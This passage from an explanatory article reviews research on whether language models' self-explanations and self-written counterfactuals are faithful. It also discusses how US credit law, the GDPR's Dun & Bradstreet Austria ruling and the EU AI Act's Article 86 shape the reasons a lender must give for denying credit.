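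| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations worked better in every family. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on her low salary and junior position. When the researchers replaced her with a similar employee who had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that the new employee would stay and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they used that model's own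 explanation and wrong when they used the other's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which an outside observer couldn't get from the models' answers. The results for the Gemma models suggest that rereading earlier reasoning doesn't fully explain this, since these models write no reasoning before they answer.

But the advantage is small. Explanations from models in other families gave about 88% to 95% of the improvement, although those models had no information about the original model except its answer. Their explanations might still have been accurate, because models that learn from similar text may weigh the same features in similar ways. Even so, most of the improvement isn't evidence that a model can report on itself.

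Even the remaining advantage doesn't require a model to inspect its own reasoning. If GPT-5.2 has learned to associate short tenure with leaving, that association could shape both its prediction and its explanation, which would make the two match.

### How far the positive result extends

Average NSG varied a lot by subject, from 43% for the diabetes records to only 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas. All the Gemma models had a negative NSG on the dilemmas, which means predictors would have done better without their explanations. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%.

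Every question in the main experiment had two possible answers, and most described a person by a short list of features. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on written questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to generate the changed versions. On these questions, NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers don't yet have a way to apply NSG to longer answers, such as a report or a piece of advice.

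The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors were already better at guessing without help, so they improved by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three weaker ones. All the predictors were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person would learn from the same explanations.

### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

A self-explanation can also be a counterfactual. The lender could ask its model to change Ben's application so that the model would approve it, then give the changed application back to the model to check whether it does.

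*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters could edit inputs from six datasets so that their own answers would change. An edited input, or counterfactual, was valid if it changed the model's answer as intended. In response to a plain request, between 42% and 99% of counterfactuals were valid on film reviews, depending on the model, but no model managed more than 13% on school mathematics problems. The paper also tested asking each model to name the parts of the input behind its answer and then change only those. This raised one Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems from 0% to over 70%, but the other models stayed at 10% or below.

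In one of these problems, someone fills a box with sweets and brownies, and the answer is the box's final weight, 16 pounds. A Llama model solved it correctly. The researchers then asked the model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It increased the first amount of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When they gave the model the revised problem, it answered 26.

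With the plain request, the same Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. That conversation included the target answer, so the model may have repeated it. A fair test therefore has to start a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked whether such counterfactuals were also minimal. They built three small datasets, on incomes, house prices and heart disease, that contained every possible combination of two to four features. By running each of seven models on every combination, they could find the nearest input that really changed its answer. They then measured how far the model's own counterfactual overshot it:

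$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M).$$

Here $z$ is the original record, $z'$ is the model's counterfactual, and $z_M$ is the nearest record that changes the answer. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, nearly all the counterfactuals the models gave were valid, but they were far from minimal. Those from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but overshot by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To get a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest and best-equipped house in the dataset 46% of the time. A reader learns little from this about how small a change would have been enough, just as Ana would learn little from hearing that the lender would have approved her with a perfect record.

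When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The valid counterfactuals were close to minimal, but in most of the others the model gave the changed record the same answer as before, so the explanation was false. Across all models and datasets, only 15% of the counterfactuals made the smallest change that would work.

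Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple reasons for this. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for the models with the strongest reasoning, which could compare distances almost perfectly. The answers were also fairly stable when the question was reworded. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings.

The models did not seem to try to predict their own behavior. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B calculated the distances but treated the decision as if some other model would make it. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

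*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports more favourable results on validity. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the share of valid counterfactuals, averaged over three ways of prompting, rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all the experiments, the share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

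This shows that larger models are better at producing an edit that changes their answer, but not necessarily that they are better at predicting their own behavior. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review will change almost any competent classifier's prediction. A model can therefore succeed by using general features of positive reviews, without any information about where its own decision boundary lies. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit kept, but don't claim to have found the smallest possible edit.

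Asking the model to name the important words before changing them usually made its edits smaller and increased their overlap with words that people had marked as important. But these edits changed the answer more often than edits from the plain prompt in only 11 of 20 comparisons. The extra step made the explanations look more like human ones without reliably making them more accurate.

### Testing the tests on edited models

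All these tests would be easier to trust if we knew which explanations were faithful. Zaman and Srivastava tried to create explanations whose faithfulness is known by editing the facts a model has learned. For example, they edited one version of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

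Like Chan and colleagues in their comparison of tests for feature attributions, Zaman and Srivastava count how often a test gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbf{1}\left[F(u) > F(v)\right].$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ and $v$ are the faithful and unfaithful explanations in a pair, and $F$ is the test's score. The bracketed term is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher and 0 otherwise. A test that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5.

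They applied seven tests to two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four tasks. Several tests apply to reasoning that a model writes before it answers. "Early answering" cuts this reasoning short, and the reasoning counts as more faithful if the answer changes. "Paraphrasing" rewords the reasoning, which counts as less faithful if the answer changes. The table shows some results for fact-checking questions like the one about Rihanna, and for questions that ask how many objects in a list belong to a category.

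| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability on the same question | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

These tests, which researchers use to decide whether explanations are faithful, performed poorly. Paraphrasing was the most reliable and scored above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, but the difference from 0.5 was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. On one task, early answering did well for one model and worse than chance for the other.

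The formula counts a tie as a failure, so the scores near zero are not as bad as they look. The inserted-word test gives only a pass or a fail. If neither explanation mentions the inserted word, both get the same result and the test scores 0 for that pair. A score of 0.000 therefore probably reflects ties between the explanations rather than better results for the unfaithful ones.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that tests did much better when they measured changes in probability instead of giving a pass or fail. The early answering test's score rose from 0.030 to 0.752 for Qwen on the fact-checking task. But part of that improvement must come from breaking ties, since random numbers would score about 0.5.

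Their simulatability test has a different problem. It measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the answer to the *same* question. Both edited models answer no, and both explanations would lead someone to predict no, so the test can barely distinguish them. But if we asked "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", the first model should answer no and the second yes, and the two explanations would lead to different predictions. NSG uses other questions, so the low score isn't evidence against it.

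The experiment also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between cities and countries, so we can't be confident that the explanations marked as faithful for that task were faithful. The results also may not carry over to explanations that models write themselves, because in the main experiments the researchers wrote the explanations from templates and put the edited facts in the prompt.

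### Why the findings seem to conflict

The pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible because the studies tested different claims. Suppose the lender's model relies mainly on missed payments and debt ratios, but an employee's suggestion to deny an application can also change its decision. If the model attributes a denial to a missed payment and omits the suggestion that changed its decision, the explanation would fail Turpin and colleagues' test. The explanation could still have a high NSG, because knowing that missed payments matter helps people predict the model's decisions on most other applications.

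A counterfactual that a model writes about its own answer is a more precise claim than an ordinary reason. If a model explains that a patient's high blood pressure put him at risk, someone predicting the model's answers can reasonably guess that much lower blood pressure would change the answer, without knowing whether the change would happen at 128 or 120. A model asked for the smallest change that would alter its answer has to get that threshold right, so it can fail this test even if its ordinary explanations are useful.

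Some of the difference could be due to progress, because Mayne and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 than in 2025. But even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about 18% to 30% of the time. Some explanations could also be badly wrong even if explanations improve predictions on average. If a predictor makes 30 mistakes in 100 guesses, explanations could correct 14 of them and cause 5 new ones, and NSG would still be 0.30.

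None of the results on NSG or self-written counterfactuals shows that a model computed its answer in the way it describes. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection about self-consistency implies that a model's explanations could match its answers perfectly and still misdescribe how it reached them.

Ben therefore has reason to treat the model's paragraph as a useful guess about why it turned him down, but not as proof. The lender can test that guess by giving the model his application without the missed payment, then without the high debt ratio, then without either. The lender should start a new conversation each time and repeat each test in case the answer varies.

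## Which criterion fits when the law requires an explanation?

Federal law in the United States entitles Ben to the main reasons a lender turned him down. European law gives rejected applicants similar rights. These laws establish who will read the explanation and what it is for, which rules out some of the criteria researchers use, although none of the laws specifies a test of faithfulness.

### What a US lender has to disclose

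The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. They require a lender that denies credit to give its principal reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. Under the rule as BankersOnline quotes it, telling Ben that his score was too low isn't enough.

Most of the detail is in *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These rules put faithfulness before plausibility. The original lender couldn't cite Ana's postcode, however believable she might find it, and would have to disclose a real reason even if it looked odd. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile",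 which a lender must report even if the applicant can't see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan.

The interpretation leaves lenders a lot of choice, though. It doesn't set a number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It can also choose how to select the reasons. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the largest shortfalls, but one uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

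These two methods can disagree. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant the following points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 24 |

Compared with people who just passed, her largest shortfall is in the length of her credit history (12 points against 10). Compared with everyone, it is in her payment history (18 against 14). A lender that reported only one reason could report either.

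Both methods also assume that each factor adds points independently of the others, but how many points Ben's missed payment adds to his score depends on his debt ratio.

Some of the CFPB's comments concern how the decision was made as well as its result. If an application passes a scoring stage and an employee then denies it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score included the same factors. By the same logic, the payment-first lender should cite Ben's missed payment but not his debt ratio, because its program never checked the ratio. Shanklin and colleagues treat the duty as being accurate about the model's behaviour, which is probably close enough for most scoring models. But a test that compares only inputs and outputs couldn't detect the error if a payment-first lender cited the debt ratio.

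### The position after 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the CFPB stated in a circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. In 2025, it withdrew this circular and a related one from 2023 as part of a broader withdrawal of guidance. Lenders and applicants lost a clear statement about algorithms, but the duty didn't change because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, it comes from the statute and the official interpretation, which are still in place.

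A final rule of April 2026, which took effect on 21 July, then changed other parts of Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminated the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special-purpose credit programs. Under the effects test, a lender could be liable for a practice that was neutral on its face but harmed a protected group more than others.

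Two lawsuits challenge these changes. In the first, the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments will continue until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Rouzer (2026) announced the second on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The rule didn't change the duty to send notices, but it may affect what else lenders look for. For an effects test, a lender would check whether a feature like the postcode flag predicts its decisions, even if the model doesn't use that feature. Regulation B still bans treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Applying that ban starts with finding out whether the model used the characteristic, which is a question about interventions.

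### A bank's procedure for picking reasons

When a model just adds up its factors, choosing the principal reasons is fairly easy. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, point out that it becomes difficult once factors interact. They worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, which later applied for a patent on their procedure. Shanklin and colleagues describe how it works:

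1. Group related features into factors that a customer would understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or invented, as the reference.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, using the approved applicant's values as the reference values.
4. Report the factors with the largest Shapley values.

Each value is one factor's share of the gap between the two applicants' scores, and the lender can calculate it just by running the model.

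The procedure amounts to a test of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, it ranks notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. That version resets different groups of factors to the reference values and checks whether the score falls further when the group includes more of the factors in the notice. The bank therefore also chooses a criterion when it chooses this procedure, and that choice needs its own justification.

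### Which approved applicant should be the reference?

Nair and colleagues illustrated their procedure with a strong reference applicant, whose value for each feature was at the favourable 75th percentile. They also discussed other references, including the point on the decision boundary closest to the rejected applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the notice supports a reference near the boundary. The notice explains why the lender denied an application rather than approving it, so approval is the foil. One of the CFPB's two example methods uses people who only just passed as the reference. Congress also wanted the notices to teach applicants something. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history saying that people should benefit from learning, for example, that they had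 changed jobs too recently. Comparing an applicant with someone who barely qualified teaches her more about where she fell short than comparing her with an ideal customer.

The original lender shows how much this choice can matter. It approves people with no problems (a score of 0) and people whose only problem is a short credit history (a score of 0.2).

| Approved reference | Ana's shares ($M$, $D$, $H$) | Ben's shares ($M$, $D$, $H$) |
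|---|---|---|
| No problems | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Short credit history only | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

With the ideal applicant as the reference, a two-reason notice would list Ana's short credit history, although it made no difference to the denial. Using the borderline applicant instead removes credit history for both of them and leaves exactly the factors that were reasons for the decision.

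However, there can be more than one possible reference near the boundary. Suppose the lender used the formula $0.4M + 0.4D + 0.2H$ instead. Someone whose only problem is a missed payment or a high debt ratio would score 0.4 and be narrowly approved. If the lender compared Ben with the applicant who missed a payment, his own missed payment would get a share of 0, because they both have one. If it compared him with the applicant who has a high debt ratio, his debt ratio would get 0. Using the average of everyone who just passed, as in the CFPB's example, would take this choice away from the lender.

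### How should two factors share a joint effect?

Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice is much less helpful when factors interact. In their example, the score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score means more risk. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the score by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

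The applicant has all four problems, so she is 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the lender approves anyone less than 6 above it.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall if she corrects it alone | What remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | approve |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | approve |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | deny |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | deny |

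A notice giving two reasons based on Shapley shares would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the other factors would help her more, and with this limit either correction alone would get her the loan. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the utilisation figure in her file was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

The commitment is visible in the criterion too. The notice naming delinquency and inquiries scores 0.69 on the version of faithfulness correlation that matches the bank's procedure, and one naming the short history and high utilisation scores 0.43. Comprehensiveness is instead highest for delinquency paired with either of the interacting factors, because correcting that pair would lower the log-odds by 7.

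The Shapley shares split the joint effect, which avoids counting the same 4 points twice, once for each factor. That would be a good reason to use them if "principal reasons" meant the factors responsible for the largest parts of the gap. But the notice doesn't include shares, and the CFPB's interpretation doesn't settle how to divide a joint effect.

Ranking factors by what happens when the applicant corrects each one alone isn't a safe replacement, because Ben's notice would then begin with his credit history. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this problem but don't propose a new rule.

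One candidate is to find the smallest sets of corrections that would have reversed the decision and name the factors in those sets first. Ben's notice would then cite his missed payment and his debt ratio, and the other applicant's would cite her short credit history and high utilisation. This fits the purpose of helping people improve their applications. But which factors come first depends on how far the applicant is from approval. If the limit were 3 instead of 6, she would have to correct two factors, and delinquency would be one of them whichever pair she chose. Regulators might also not accept the method. In its interpretation, the CFPB expressly approves any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but it didn't write those examples with interactions in mind.

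### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that right covers.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts.

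An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also thought the company should supply a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, but the complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

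The Court therefore requires an explanation to be both accurate and understandable. A printout of the model would not be understandable, and the company's account of equal weighting would be inaccurate if the real assessment worked differently. In that case, the company has to explain how the real assessment reached its result.

The judgment also suggests, much as Wachter and colleagues propose, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". This is only a suggestion about one kind of case, so it doesn't establish that any valid counterfactual will do. The Court also wants people to understand which of their data the company used. "Without the missed payment, the lender would have approved you" wouldn't tell Ana that the lender had used her credit history. The lender would do better to tell her also which other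 entries it had used and whether changing any of them would have made a difference.

The purpose of the right supports the same conclusion, because the Court ties the right to a person's ability to express her view of an automated decision and contest it. To contest a denial, Ben needs to know every factor that was enough on its own to produce it. If he doesn't know about the debt ratio and proves only that the missed payment was a mistake, he still won't get the loan.

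### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

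"Main elements" is vaguer than the American rule about factors actually scored, but Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's *role*. If an employee denies Ben's application after reading a model's recommendation, an accurate account of the model's score wouldn't tell Ben how much the employee relied on it. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, Article 86 would favour much the same content as the judgment on the GDPR.

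It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a credit model high-risk doesn't apply yet. A lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, while an applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring in its annex.

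### What a short list of reasons takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) object that both kinds of legal explanation rest on hidden assumptions. Ben, for example, might spend a year paying off his debts because the lender told him that it would have approved him with a lower ratio, and he took this as a promise about future decisions. If the lender has raised its standards or retrained its model by then, it can turn him down again, even though its explanation accurately described the old model.

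An American lender also doesn't have to say which way a listed factor should change, so the applicant has to work it out. "Number of credit accounts" could mean too many or too few. Even when the direction seems obvious, a flexible model might approve an income of $35,000 and deny one of $36,000.

Lenders can deal with some of these assumptions by choosing a monotonic model, in which an improvement in a factor never makes the applicant look riskier. Nair and colleagues discuss monotonicity as a desirable property for credit models. A monotonic model can't approve an applicant at one value of a factor and deny the same applicant at a better value. For the remaining assumptions, the lender could state the limits of its explanation, for example that the result applies to the model it used in March and to a change in one entry with the others held fixed. This makes the notice longer, but it keeps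 applicants from mistaking a true statement about the model for advice.

### Lenders who can choose the explanation

A lender may also have reasons to prefer one accurate explanation to another. Shanklin and colleagues cite Bordt, Finck and colleagues' *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) to support the point that ambiguity can let providers select explanations that are hard to contest. Under the additive formula, the lender could remove either of Ben's main problems from his list without misreporting any numbers, by choosing a different borderline applicant as the reference.

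This matters most for discrimination, which the notices are partly meant to discourage. Suppose a lender denies everyone who has missed a payment, and also denies every woman. It tells a woman who missed a payment that this was the reason for her denial. The missed payment was enough to deny her, and changing her recorded sex would not have reversed the decision, so an ordinary counterfactual wouldn't expose the discrimination either. The notice would break the American rule against leaving out a principal reason, but she couldn't tell that from reading it.

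Publishing the criterion, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, would help. If a lender had to announce in advance its reference and its way of dividing joint effects, it couldn't choose them case by case. It could still announce a rule that suited it, and applicants would still have to trust that it had followed the rule.

Someone independent therefore also needs access to the model. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't simply refuse to explain because of trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The court described this as a way to balance the interests involved, not as a test of whether the explanation is true. But an authority that has the real scoring rule could also use it to check the explanation.

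An auditor with access to the model could quickly expose the lender that rejects women by taking the records of men with no missed payments, changing only the entry for sex, and seeing each approval turn into a denial. The auditor would still need the published criterion to decide which of several true reasons is a "principal" one. The lender would also have to keep the version of the model that made each decision, since a newer one could give a different answer.
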